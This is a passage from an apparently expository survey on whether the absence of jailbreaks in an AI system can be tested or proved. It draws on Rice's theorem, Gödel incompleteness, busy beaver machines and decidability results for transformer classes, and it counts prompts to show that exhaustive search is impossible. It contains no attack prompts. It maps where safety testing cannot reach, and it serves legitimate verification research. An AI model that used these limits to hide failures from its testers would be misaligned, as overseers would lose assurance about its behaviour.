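The innermost part is a tower of eight tens. The next tower has as many tens as the value of the first, and the last has as many tens as the value of the second. The record machine's table has only 12 entries, so a tester could read the whole system in a minute, but nobody could ever write down its shortest failing prompt.

Nobody knows the exact value of BB(6). On October 30, 2026, a list of the six-state machines that still lacked a formal proof either way had 1,303 entries. One of the unsolved machines, called Antihydra, turns out to follow a simple sequence of whole numbers. Start at 8 and keep multiplying by 3/2, rounding down whenever the result isn't whole:

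8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

Antihydra halts, and the system built from it has a jailbreak, if and only if at some point the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about as unpredictably as coin tosses, this will almost certainly never happen. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability at about 10 to the power −224 million. They also caution that poor probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does. The absence claim for this system is therefore very probably true, but it is unproven, and a proof may be very hard to find.

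### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that almost every property of a program's behavior is undecidable, including whether it never prints a certain text.

A program's behavior here means, for each input, either the output it gives or the fact that it runs forever without giving one. If a property depends only on behavior, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

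The proof is another reduction from halting. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. For any program P, we can build a new program that first runs P and then, if P halts, runs q on the input. The new program behaves exactly like q if P halts and runs forever on every input if P doesn't, so it has the property exactly when P halts. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore decide halting. If the program that runs forever *has* the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it and the answers swapped.

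There is no general test for whether a program always answers politely, ever reveals a password, or ever gives a correct answer to anything. Amer and colleagues prove a version of this result for programs that act as they run, for example by sending commands to a device. They judge a program by its sequence of actions, because a program can do harm without ever finishing and returning a result.

Rice's proof needs programs that can run forever, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a chatbot that always stops. It's undecidable whether a program in general refuses the prompt "hello", but if the program always stops, we can run it and see. It's still undecidable whether such a program refuses *every* prompt, as the systems Sₚ show. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out exactly which properties an algorithm can decide or confirm for certain families of programs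 that always stop, such as those that run in polynomial time.

The same paper describes a refinement, published by Norman Shapiro in 1956, about confirming a property instead of deciding it. If an algorithm can read a program's text and confirm some property of its behavior whenever the program has it, then another algorithm can do the same without seeing the text, by checking what the program does on inputs it chooses. The second algorithm confirms the property after finitely many results, so those results must guarantee it. No finite set of refusals can guarantee an absence claim, because another program could give the same refusals and fail on some other prompt. Reading the code can save a lot of time, as it does with the five-state machine, but it does not make absence claims confirmable in general.

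Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of how a program is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. A tester can likewise check whether a program's code contains a particular filter. Sometimes a feature of the code is enough to guarantee good behavior. If a program's last step replaces whatever it was going to print with the word "no", it will never print anything harmful, and a reader can see that from the code.

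### One system and all systems

The theorem on absence claims still leaves room for proofs about particular systems, and many systems have easy ones.

For instance, take a Turing machine that, when it reads a 0 in its starting state, writes a 0, moves right and stays in the same state. Every cell it reaches holds a 0, so it moves right forever, and the system built from it has no failing input. Or let P search for whole numbers with x² − 3y² = 2. The one-line proof that this equation has no solution also proves that Sₚ is safe. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise cautions that Rice's theorem does not forbid settling particular cases.

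Most of the proofs for the five-state machines also share a pattern. A configuration is a complete description of a machine at one moment: its state, its position and the contents of its tape. To show that a machine never halts, Blanchard and colleagues usually look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that no step leads out of. The machine stays in the set, so it never halts. They don't need to know exactly which configurations the machine visits, because a larger set that is easier to describe is enough.

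This handled almost all the machines, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparently chaotic behavior, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by running it one step at a time. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In 2003 the programmer Georgi Georgiev published a search that left 43 five-state machines unsolved, and researchers have since settled every one. For each machine that never halts, the absence claim about the corresponding system was already true before anyone found a proof.

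But every correct method fails to confirm at least one safe system. Let M be a method that never confirms a false absence claim. Kleene's construction again gives a system that, on a prompt of n tokens, runs M on the system's own text for n steps. If M has confirmed by then that the system has no failing input, the system prints the harmful text. Otherwise it refuses.

If M ever confirmed that this system is safe, every sufficiently long prompt would produce the harmful text, and the confirmed claim would be false. Since M never confirms a false claim, it never confirms that this system is safe. But then the system always refuses, so it is safe.

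We were able to prove that the system is safe because we knew that M makes no mistakes. We could add this system to a list of exceptions for M to confirm, but that would make M a new program, and the same construction would give a different safe system that the new program misses.

### A safe system that a theory cannot prove safe

One method is to go through all the proofs in a formal theory T (a set of axioms and rules) and stop at the first proof that the system has no failing input. If T is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, this method never confirms a false claim. When a system has a failing input, a finite run shows the failure, and T can prove that the run ends in failure. T would contradict itself if it also proved that the system has no failing input. So by the argument above, some system has no failing input, but T cannot prove it.

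For a natural example, let K be a program that goes through all the proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. A system built from K runs it for n steps on a prompt of n tokens, prints the harmful text if K has halted, and refuses otherwise. If T is consistent, K never halts and the system refuses every prompt.

Now suppose that T could prove that this system has no failing input. The system has no failing input exactly when K never halts, and K never halts exactly when T is consistent. These steps are elementary enough to carry out inside T, so T would prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that no consistent theory of this kind can do that. The system is therefore safe, but T cannot prove it, however long a proof we allow. (If T also never wrongly proves that a program halts, it can't prove that the system is unsafe either.)

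Researchers have written out such programs for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms that can express almost all ordinary mathematics. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states that ZF with the axiom of choice cannot prove runs forever. That machine depends on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof, but later machines search for a contradiction directly.

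These machines have become much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a 432-state machine from August 2025 and four smaller ones from October 11 to 21, 2026, the smallest with 215 states. The last three have computer-checked proofs. A table for 215 states has 430 entries, so if ZF is consistent, a system that ZF cannot prove safe could fit on a few printed pages.

This also limits what ZF can prove about when to stop searching. For systems built from 215-state machines, BB(215) is a correct stopping length. Suppose ZF could prove that BB(215) is at most some particular number N. Then, by working through N steps of the machine that searches for contradictions, it could prove that this machine doesn't halt within N steps and so never halts. That would prove ZF's own consistency, which ZF can't do if it is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, it can't prove any particular stopping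 length correct for these systems, however large. It can do so for five states, and nobody knows where between 6 and 215 states this first becomes impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it happens by 20.

A tester need not doubt that the 215-state system is safe. Anyone who would accept a proof in ZF as good evidence of safety already trusts that ZF is consistent, and if ZF is consistent, the system is safe. They could add "ZF is consistent" as an axiom, and the larger theory would prove the system safe in a few lines. But the larger theory has its own program that searches for contradictions, and therefore its own safe system that it can't prove safe. Adding more axioms has the same result, as long as the theory stays consistent and a program can still list its axioms.

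## Whether the theorem reaches transformers

Each system Sₚ runs an arbitrary program for as many steps as the prompt has tokens. Nearly all language models are transformers, which instead process a prompt in a fixed number of layers, however long the prompt is. There is no obvious way to build every Sₚ as a transformer, so the proof that no method confirms every true absence claim might not apply to transformers.

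Researchers study this as the *emptiness problem*, which is to decide whether a model that accepts or rejects each text accepts any text. A tester can count a prompt as accepted when the system gives a harmful output on it. Claiming that no jailbreak exists then means claiming that the model accepts nothing. Whether an algorithm can solve the problem for every transformer depends on details of how transformers combine information and round numbers.

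### Attention, position and precision

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates the list at every position in two steps. The first step, *attention*, computes a score for each position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the lists. The second step applies the same small neural network to the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model accepts or rejects based on a number at the final position.

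Real models convert scores into weights with softmax, the same function that gives the probabilities of the next token. Theorists often use simpler rules. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of four positions with scores 3, 7, 4 and 7. *Average-hard attention* splits the weight equally between the positions with the highest score, giving 0, ½, 0, ½. *Unique-hard attention* puts all the weight on one of them, such as the leftmost, giving 0, 1, 0, 0. Softmax would give about 0.01, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.48.

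An average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so a transformer needs another source of information about word order. A *positional encoding* adds position-dependent numbers to each token's list. *Masking*, which chatbots use, lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

Finally, computers round numbers to a limited number of bits. At *fixed precision*, as on real hardware, every number has the same number of bits however long the prompt is. At *logarithmic precision*, doubling the prompt's length adds a constant number of bits to each number. This gives each number about enough bits to store a token's position, which takes 20 bits for a prompt of a million tokens.

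### Checking a record of a computation

Encoders are transformers that classify a text without generating anything. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved that emptiness is undecidable for one family of encoders with average-hard attention and an unusually informative positional encoding.

Their proof starts from a puzzle with square tiles and rules for which kinds may go side by side and which may go one above the other. The player builds a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, starting with a given tile and trying to end a row with another given tile. The staircase can have any number of rows. No algorithm can tell for every set of rules whether the puzzle has a solution, because the rows can record the successive steps of a Turing machine, with a last tile that fits only if the machine halts.

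For any such puzzle, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange build a four-layer transformer whose tokens are tiles. It reads the staircase row by row and accepts exactly the correct solutions. A tile's right-hand neighbor is the next token in the text. If we count rows from 0, the tile above a tile in row i comes i + 1 tokens later. The positional encoding gives each token its position and the sum of the positions up to it. The first two layers use these to compute the token's row and column. The third layer checks the rules at every position at once, and the fourth combines the results.

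The prompt contains a complete record of the Turing machine's run, and this transformer only checks that each piece of the record fits its neighbors. The check takes the same few layers however long the record is. So a transformer can have a failing input exactly when some program halts, even if the transformer could never run that program.

The result still holds at logarithmic precision, because the numbers in the proof grow slowly enough to fit. But the proof relies on average-hard attention and a particular positional encoding, neither of which real models use, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether the result holds for softmax attention.

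### Letter counts and Hilbert's tenth problem

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) settled the question for a much simpler model in *The Counting Power of Transformers*. The model uses softmax and two attention layers, with no positional encoding or masking. It gives the same answer for aab and aba because its output depends only on how often each letter occurs. They showed that it can still check polynomial equations between those counts. Deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matiyasevich proved undecidable in 1970.

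Consider a model that accepts a text when

(#a)² = 2(#b)² + 1,

where #a is the number of a's and #b the number of b's. This is the earlier equation x² − 2y² = 1 with letter counts as the unknowns, so three a's and two b's solve it. An end marker follows every text, so aaabb takes up six positions. The model processes it as follows:

1. The first attention layer gives all positions equal weight. The averages are the shares of a's, b's and end markers, which are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.
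2. At each position that holds an a, the small network keeps the share of a's, and at all others it replaces it with 0. It treats the other two shares in the same way.
3. The second attention layer averages again. Three of the six positions hold 3/6 and the rest hold 0, so the average is 9/36. The other two averages are 4/36 and 1/36.
4. The last network computes 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, and the model accepts.

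For a text of n letters, the final result is ((#a)² − 2(#b)² − 1)/(n + 1)². The numerator is a whole number, so the result is either zero or at least 1/(n + 1)² away from zero. The model can distinguish these cases because it has already computed 1/(n + 1)² from the end marker. It accepts "a", the ten orderings of "aaabb", texts with 17 a's and 12 b's, and so on.

Changing one weight in the last network removes the "+ 1". The new model accepts a text when (#a)² = 2(#b)², and it rejects every non-empty text. A search would never establish this, but a short proof does. Suppose some non-empty texts satisfy the equation, and take one with the fewest a's. Let x be its number of a's and y its number of b's, so that x² = 2y². Neither number is zero, because if one were, both would be, and the text would be empty. Since x² is even, x is even too, say x = 2z. Then 4z² = 2y², so y² = 2z². A text with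 y a's and z b's therefore also satisfies the equation, and it has fewer a's because y is smaller than x. This contradicts the choice of text, so no non-empty text satisfies the equation.

Small changes can also make the shortest text that exposes a failure very long. If the equation is (#a)² = 61(#b)² + 1 and the text must contain at least one b, the smallest solution has 1,766,319,049 a's and 226,153,980 b's. A tester would see only rejections on texts shorter than about two billion letters.

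The construction works for any polynomial equation. Each unknown gets its own letter, and extra letters stand for intermediate products, so no step multiplies more than two counts. For example, x³ = y + 7 becomes u = x · x and u · x = y + 7. The same two attention layers can check all the equations at the same time. The resulting transformer accepts some text exactly when the original equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. No algorithm can tell which equations have one, so no algorithm solves the emptiness problem for these transformers.

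This proof needs two layers because one round of averaging does not yield products. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues show that emptiness is decidable for a single layer of average-hard attention, but they leave the question open for a single softmax layer.

To check whether training can produce this sort of counting, they also trained small softmax encoders to recognize texts in which #b is at most (#a)ᵏ, for k from 1 to 5, using texts of up to 500 letters. The best models were at least 99% accurate on new texts of those lengths and at least 94% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. Training can therefore get close to a nonlinear rule, but the undecidability proof needs a model that is exactly right at every length.

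It also needs enough precision to distinguish 0 from 1/(n + 1)². Logarithmic precision is enough, but fixed precision isn't. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit floating-point format is 2⁻²⁴, so 1/(n + 1)² rounds to zero once a text is several thousand letters long.

### Where the model rounds

The letter-count proof covers models without masking, but chatbots use masking. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for masked models. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language that *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls the standard formalism for studying decoder-only softmax transformers, the type behind most chatbots. A C-RASP program can count what has appeared so far and compare sums of these counts, but it has no instruction for multiplying them.

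Yang and colleagues get multiplication from the order of the letters. To represent 2 · 3 = 6, write xx and then the block zzyZZY three times:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The program checks that y and Y alternate, with z's only before a y and Z's only before a Y. It also checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's at each y, and that the two counts are equal at each Y. Each block of z's must then contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of y's. The program therefore checks a multiplication using only addition and comparison. The proof then uses Hilbert's tenth problem again.

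This makes emptiness undecidable for masked softmax transformers with two layers, even if they store every number outside attention at fixed precision. The proof requires only that they compute the attention average without rounding. If they round the attention weights too, emptiness becomes decidable, and the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long in the size of the model.

Rounding matters this much because attention weights shrink as more positions share them. Suppose attention splits its weight equally between a start marker and every a in the text, so that each gets 1/(#a + 1). If the model rounds down to s binary digits after the point, these weights become zero once the text has 2ˢ a's, and the model can't count any further. But a model could use this rounding to accept exactly the texts with at least 2ˢ a's. With s = 16, it would reject every text with fewer than 65,536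 a's and accept all others. Yang and colleagues use texts of this kind to show that their exponential bound can't be improved in general.

The undecidability proof also relies on translating C-RASP into transformers. All the translations Yang and colleagues know of use a component whose output can change abruptly, such as a rounding step or layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position. They report that another team found a computable bound for some transformers without such components, with up to two layers and unlimited precision. Real transformers normally use layer normalization.

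### The cost at fixed precision

No computable rule gives a correct stopping length for all programs, but one exists for several kinds of fixed-precision transformer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved this for encoders whose positional encoding repeats at a fixed interval, called the period, and whose arithmetic all uses a fixed number of bits. Such a model can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts a long enough text, we can cut out a piece whose length is a multiple of the period without changing the answer. Repeated cutting leaves an accepted text whose length is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the model's size, where the size includes the period and the number of bits.

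An algorithm could try every text up to that length, so the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems for which a computer can check a correctly guessed solution in exponential time. With an arbitrary positional encoding, the problem is still decidable, because numbers with b bits have only 2ᵇ possible values and the encoding must eventually repeat or stay constant. But Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is then NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. This rules out any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the model.

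For unique-hard attention, the worst case is longer still. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, start with a model that accepts only texts containing a complete binary count, such as

0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#

At each # sign, the model checks that the number just before it is one more than the number before the previous # sign. If each number has N binary digits, the text must have 2ᴺ numbers, although the model's size grows only polynomially with N.

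They then let the count restart repeatedly, which makes the text a table with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. A cell can find the cell above it by attending to the most recent place where the same number occurred. Each row can hold a Turing machine's tape of 2ᴺ cells, and the transformer checks that each row follows correctly from the last. If the machine counts through all the binary numbers that fit on its tape, the shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ᴺ letters. For N = 4 that minimum is 65,536, and for N = 8 it has 78 digits.

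Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness for these models is EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using memory exponential in the model's size, and every other problem solvable with that much memory reduces to it. They say that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in less than doubly exponential time. The difficulty comes from finding the most recent match. If masked attention always chooses the earliest match instead, the complexity drops to NEXPTIME.

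The doubly exponential bound can't be applied directly to chatbots. It concerns unique-hard attention, which can do everything that fixed-precision softmax can do and possibly more, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding question about softmax for future work. In Yang and colleagues' softmax models that round inside attention, the shortest accepted text is at most exponentially long. Bergsträßer and colleagues also assume that the computer always adds numbers in the same order, which may not be true of a hosted model that shares hardware with other users.

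Even with the exponential bound, a tester can conclude little about all prompts from testing short ones. Suppose a tester could try every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens and found no failure. This would prove the absence claim for those prompts. To extend it to all prompts, the tester would also have to know that this model's stopping length is at most 1,000, but the general bounds for a large model are far greater.

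A long failing input may have a short description, such as "the letter a, 65,536 times". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) uses this to turn exponential bounds into polynomial ones for some classes of C-RASP programs, by measuring a text's compressed length instead of its ordinary length. A search for failing inputs to such programs could try short descriptions first, although there are exponentially many of those too.

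### Models that write out steps or use a memory

The transformers discussed so far read a text once and give an answer. A chatbot instead adds one token to the text, processes the longer text to choose the next token, and repeats this until it produces an end marker. Bollig notes that the end marker may never come, in which case the output is undefined. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved in 2021 that transformers of this kind are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can carry out any computation a program can. Their proof uses hard attention and numbers of unlimited precision.

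For example, a model could simulate the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps by writing one token per step. Each token records the new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To choose the next token, the model needs the current state, which is in the last token, and the symbol in the current cell. It can find the cell by subtracting the number of left moves from the number of right moves. The symbol there is whatever the machine wrote on its last visit, or 0 if it has never been there. Attention can do both the counting and the lookup if it is exact over any distance.

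This simulation works only if the model can generate unlimited tokens, attend to all of them, and compute with precision that grows with the length of the text. A model that attends to only the last w tokens and always picks the most likely next token has finitely many possible inputs, so it must eventually stop or enter an exact loop. An algorithm can, in principle, detect such a loop.

An external memory removes the need for long texts and high precision. The table of the five-state machine has only ten entries, so a model needs to answer only ten short questions, such as what to do in state B on reading a 1. An ordinary program can ask the model a question, carry out the answer in memory, and repeat. Some fixed Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so one model with a finite list of correct answers is enough for any computation. This requires unlimited memory, unlimited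 time and the same correct answer to each question every time. A real computer's memory is finite, so the system must eventually stop or repeat itself, but a one-terabyte disk alone has about 2 to the power of eight trillion possible contents.

If a model has unlimited steps or memory, a tester can't always determine whether even a single prompt jailbreaks it. A transformer that reads a text once always stops, but a Turing-complete system may run forever on a prompt like "hello", so Rice's theorem applies to it directly.

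### From a class of models to one trained model

The table compares the results. "Cost" refers to the worst case in each class, as the size of the model grows.

| Model class | Prompt length | Emptiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with average-hard attention and position sums, at logarithmic or higher precision | Unlimited | Undecidable | No algorithm |
| Softmax encoder with two layers and no information about order, at logarithmic or higher precision | Unlimited | Undecidable | No algorithm |
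| Masked softmax transformer with two layers that rounds everywhere except inside attention | Unlimited | Undecidable | No algorithm |
| Softmax encoder with one layer and no information about order | Unlimited | Open | Unknown |
| Fixed-precision encoder with repeating positional encoding | Unlimited | Decidable | In NEXPTIME, with a shortest failing input of at most exponential length |
| Fixed-precision encoder with any positional encoding | Unlimited | Decidable | NEXPTIME-hard |
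| Masked softmax transformer that also rounds inside attention | Unlimited | Decidable | Shortest failing input of up to exponential length |
| Transformer with unique-hard attention | Unlimited | Decidable | EXPSPACE-complete, with a shortest failing input of up to doubly exponential length |
| Any of these models | Capped | Decidable | Finitely many prompts to try |
| Transformer with unlimited generated steps or memory | One fixed prompt | Undecidable | No algorithm |

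A tester cannot use any of these results to determine whether a particular trained model has a failing input. The proofs use weights chosen by hand to make the model check tilings, equations or counters, and training may never produce anything similar. Even for a model built by hand, the question can be easy to answer. The model that accepts when (#a)² = 2(#b)² belongs to an undecidable class, but a proof of a few lines answered the question for that model.

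*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a tool that checks C-RASP programs automatically, although no tool can succeed on all of them. It translates each program into Lustre, a language for processing streams of data, and verifies the result. Constructing and verifying the programs took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. A proof about such a program applies to a trained transformer only if the two agree on every prompt, which requires a separate proof.

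A decidable class can also contain models that nobody can check in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that researchers have made substantial progress in verifying simple feed-forward networks, and hold a yearly competition between verification tools, but still largely cannot verify transformers.

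## What changes when the length of the input is limited

A cap on prompt length makes the tester's question decidable, whatever model is inside the system. If the vocabulary has k tokens and no prompt may be longer than L tokens, the number of prompts is

k + k² + … + kᴸ = (kᴸ⁺¹ − k)/(k − 1),

which is finite. The tester runs the system on each prompt and applies the harm test to each output. If an output is harmful, the tester has a failing input. If the list runs out first, the tester has proved that none exists.

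Checking every allowed prompt works only if the system stops on each one and the harm test always gives an answer. If the system runs forever on "hello", the tester can still check the other prompts by dovetailing, but can never finish checking "hello". If the system samples its output, the tester must also check every seed or calculate each prompt's probability of harm.

The cap makes the systems Sₚ easy to test. Sₚ runs a program P for as many steps as the prompt has tokens, and it fails if P has halted by then. If it refuses one prompt of the maximum length, L tokens, it refuses every shorter prompt too, so a single run at that length shows whether any jailbreak exists. Suppose P is the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the cap is 131,072 tokens. The system then refuses every prompt it can receive, so the claim that no jailbreak exists is true. If the developer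 raises the cap to 50 million tokens, the claim becomes false, although nothing else about the system has changed. A tester therefore has to state the cap as part of the claim.

Even without a cap on input length, some fixed-precision transformers have a length at which an exhaustive search can stop, but that length can be exponential in the size of the model. Researchers disagree about how much the finiteness of real machines weakens the impossibility theorems, though it doesn't make an exhaustive search practical.

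### Counting the prompts

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, and their *context window*, the most text they can process at once, is 131,072 tokens. The number of prompts that fill the window is 201,088 to the power 131,072, which has 695,126 digits. Including all shorter prompts increases that number by only about 0.0005%.

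| Prompt length in tokens | Number of prompts | Time at a billion prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201,088 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 2 | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ | 40 seconds |
| 3 | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 94 days |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 52,000 years |
| 5 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 10 billion years |
| 131,072 | about 10 to the power 695,125 | about 10 to the power 695,109 years |

Dijkstra's multiplier had about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible inputs, roughly twice the number of three-token prompts. At a billion a second, a tester could now try all the multiplier's inputs in seven months.

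A billion prompts a second is a generous assumption. The larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion parameters to process each token, with roughly one multiplication per parameter. Answering a billion prompts a second with a single token each would therefore take about 5 × 10¹⁸ multiplications a second. A faster computer could test only slightly longer prompts, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 201,088. A computer that handled a billion times as many prompts a second would take about ten years to test every five-token prompt and about two million years to test every six-token prompt.

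The count is somewhat too high in practice. The window has to hold both the prompt and the reply, including any reasoning the model writes first. OpenAI reports that the smaller model averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem in a mathematics competition. Reserving 20,000 tokens lowers the exponent from 695,125 to about 589,000. Many token strings also spell the same text, since a word can be one token or several shorter ones. But any text of 131,072 lower-case letters fits in the window, because each token covers at least one letter. There are about 10 to the power 185,463 such texts, so removing duplicates doesn't help the tester.

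Newer models can have longer context windows. Kimi's open-weight model K3.1 Pro, for example, has a window of one million tokens. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, compares the largest windows to a full library shelf of text and concludes that no organization has the resources to test every string that fits.

### What it takes to prove presence and absence

If prompts are limited to L tokens, an algorithm can in principle determine whether a jailbreak exists, but proving the answer to somebody else may be much harder when there is none. A checker can confirm a jailbreak by running the model once on the failing prompt. The record of an exhaustive search proves that no jailbreak exists, but a checker has to repeat every run to confirm it.

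Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, meaning that its length and checking time are polynomial in the size of the question. A problem is in *coNP* if every "no" answer has such a certificate.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, who proved emptiness undecidable by encoding tiling puzzles, also studied the problem with a limit on input length. Given a transformer encoder and a number n, the problem is to decide whether the encoder accepts some text of at most n tokens. They assume that the encoder's running time is polynomial in its size and the length of the text, which is reasonable for real transformers, where each attention head compares every position with every other. A "yes" answer can then be checked in polynomial time by running the encoder on an accepted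 text, so the problem is in NP.

For classes that include the encoders used in the tiling proof, the problem is also *NP-complete*, which means that every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. The construction is the same, except that the staircase of tiles now has a limited number of rows. In a puzzle with ten kinds of tile and 20 rows, a solution has 210 tiles, and checking it means comparing 380 pairs of neighbors and looking at the first and last tile. If the puzzle has no solution, the obvious way to prove it is to go through up to 10²¹⁰ arrangements.

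Some unsolvable puzzles have much shorter proofs. For instance, if the rules never allow the required last tile to stand to the right of another tile, no staircase of 20 rows can end with it. But it's unlikely that every unsolvable puzzle has a short proof. Suppose that, in some proof system, every true absence claim about these encoders had a short certificate that a program could check quickly. Then every "no" to any problem in NP would have one too, because we could translate the problem into an encoder and use the encoder's certificate. That would make NP and coNP the same class, and complexity theorists have long expected them to differ.

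The size of the question depends partly on how we write n, the limit on the input's length. If we write 131,072 as a row of marks, it takes 131,072 symbols, so a text of n tokens is no longer than the written number. In binary the number takes only 18 digits, and the text is exponentially longer. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that with n in binary the problem is NEXPTIME-complete for the same classes, so no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the question. The row of marks is the better measure for a tester who can run the model on a full window. By that measure, checking one prompt takes little computation, and the difficulty is the number of prompts.

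These theorems describe how the required computation grows across a family of models, so a particular trained model could still have a short proof that it never fails. The hardness proof, like the undecidability proof, also relies on average-hard attention.

### When the harm test is undecidable

Suppose the system writes programs, and the harm test must mark those that would delete the user's files. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program. But if the system's outputs have at most n characters, there are finitely many of them, and a table could list all the harmful ones. With that table as the harm test, an exhaustive search would work again.

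Amer and colleagues point out that a correct sorting program exists for every length n, but prove that no algorithm can take n and produce one. If an algorithm could, we could test any program w by measuring its length, producing the sorting program for that length, and running it on w. This would decide the harm test, which is undecidable.

Research on small Turing machines illustrates this. There is a correct table of which five-state machines halt when started on a blank tape, and researchers took decades to complete it. There is also a correct table for six-state machines, but nobody knows whether one of them, called Antihydra, halts. No single method can complete the table for every number of states.

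To identify every harmful program with at most n characters, a tester can need only the number of them that are harmful. If the tester knows that exactly 5,000 are, they can run all the programs in rounds until 5,000 have tried to delete something, and then declare the rest harmless. This works for any harm that a tester can confirm by running the program. But no algorithm can produce the right number for every n, because that would again make the harm test decidable.

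Amer and colleagues note that their result doesn't show that any particular system with limited outputs lacks a perfect filter, or that the filter would take a lot of computation to run. A cap guarantees that a correct harm test exists, but somebody still has to find it and show that it is correct. If the tester uses a judge model instead, an exhaustive search can prove only that the judge flags nothing.

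### Exhaustive proofs on small models

Researchers have tested very small transformers on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) reports on 151 one-layer models trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running a model on all of them takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy. The average was 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers per model.

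Gross and colleagues then looked for proofs that need less computation by working out how the models do the task. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one smaller, and the model mostly copies whichever number gets the most weight. One proof uses simplified inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For the input (5, 12, 40, 9), these include (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9). They proved that if a model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. This holds because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst simplified version does.

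The number of cases now grows with the cube of the vocabulary instead of its fourth power. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than brute force. However, it guarantees an average accuracy of only 95.31%, so for a typical model it does not rule out errors on nearly 790,000 inputs. Proving that no errors exist would require a guarantee of 100%.

Even shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One that takes about 2²¹ operations guarantees 70%, and some others guarantee almost nothing. A short proof replaces parts of the model with approximations, and unless the researchers understand how the resulting errors combine, they have to assume the worst case. The assumed error can then be much larger than the real one.

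Shortcuts matter more when inputs are longer. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 20 numbers. Checking every input by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimate is about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The proof with simplified inputs took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

This approach required someone to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) names this as the main obstacle to using the approach on larger models, and explains how to construct a proof from a *crosscoder*, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into simpler features. So far the error terms are too large to guarantee anything about a full model, but the method gives meaningful bounds for some individual layers. The paper also describes 2025 work by Wu and colleagues,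 who got a better guarantee from a proof of the same length by understanding the model in more detail.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, proved absence for a small task. They trained a restricted kind of transformer that researchers can convert into readable Python code. In one task, the model had to state how often each symbol in the input occurs. One program got every answer right on a sample of test inputs but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4. It counted to seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven, so seven wasn't among the answers it could give.

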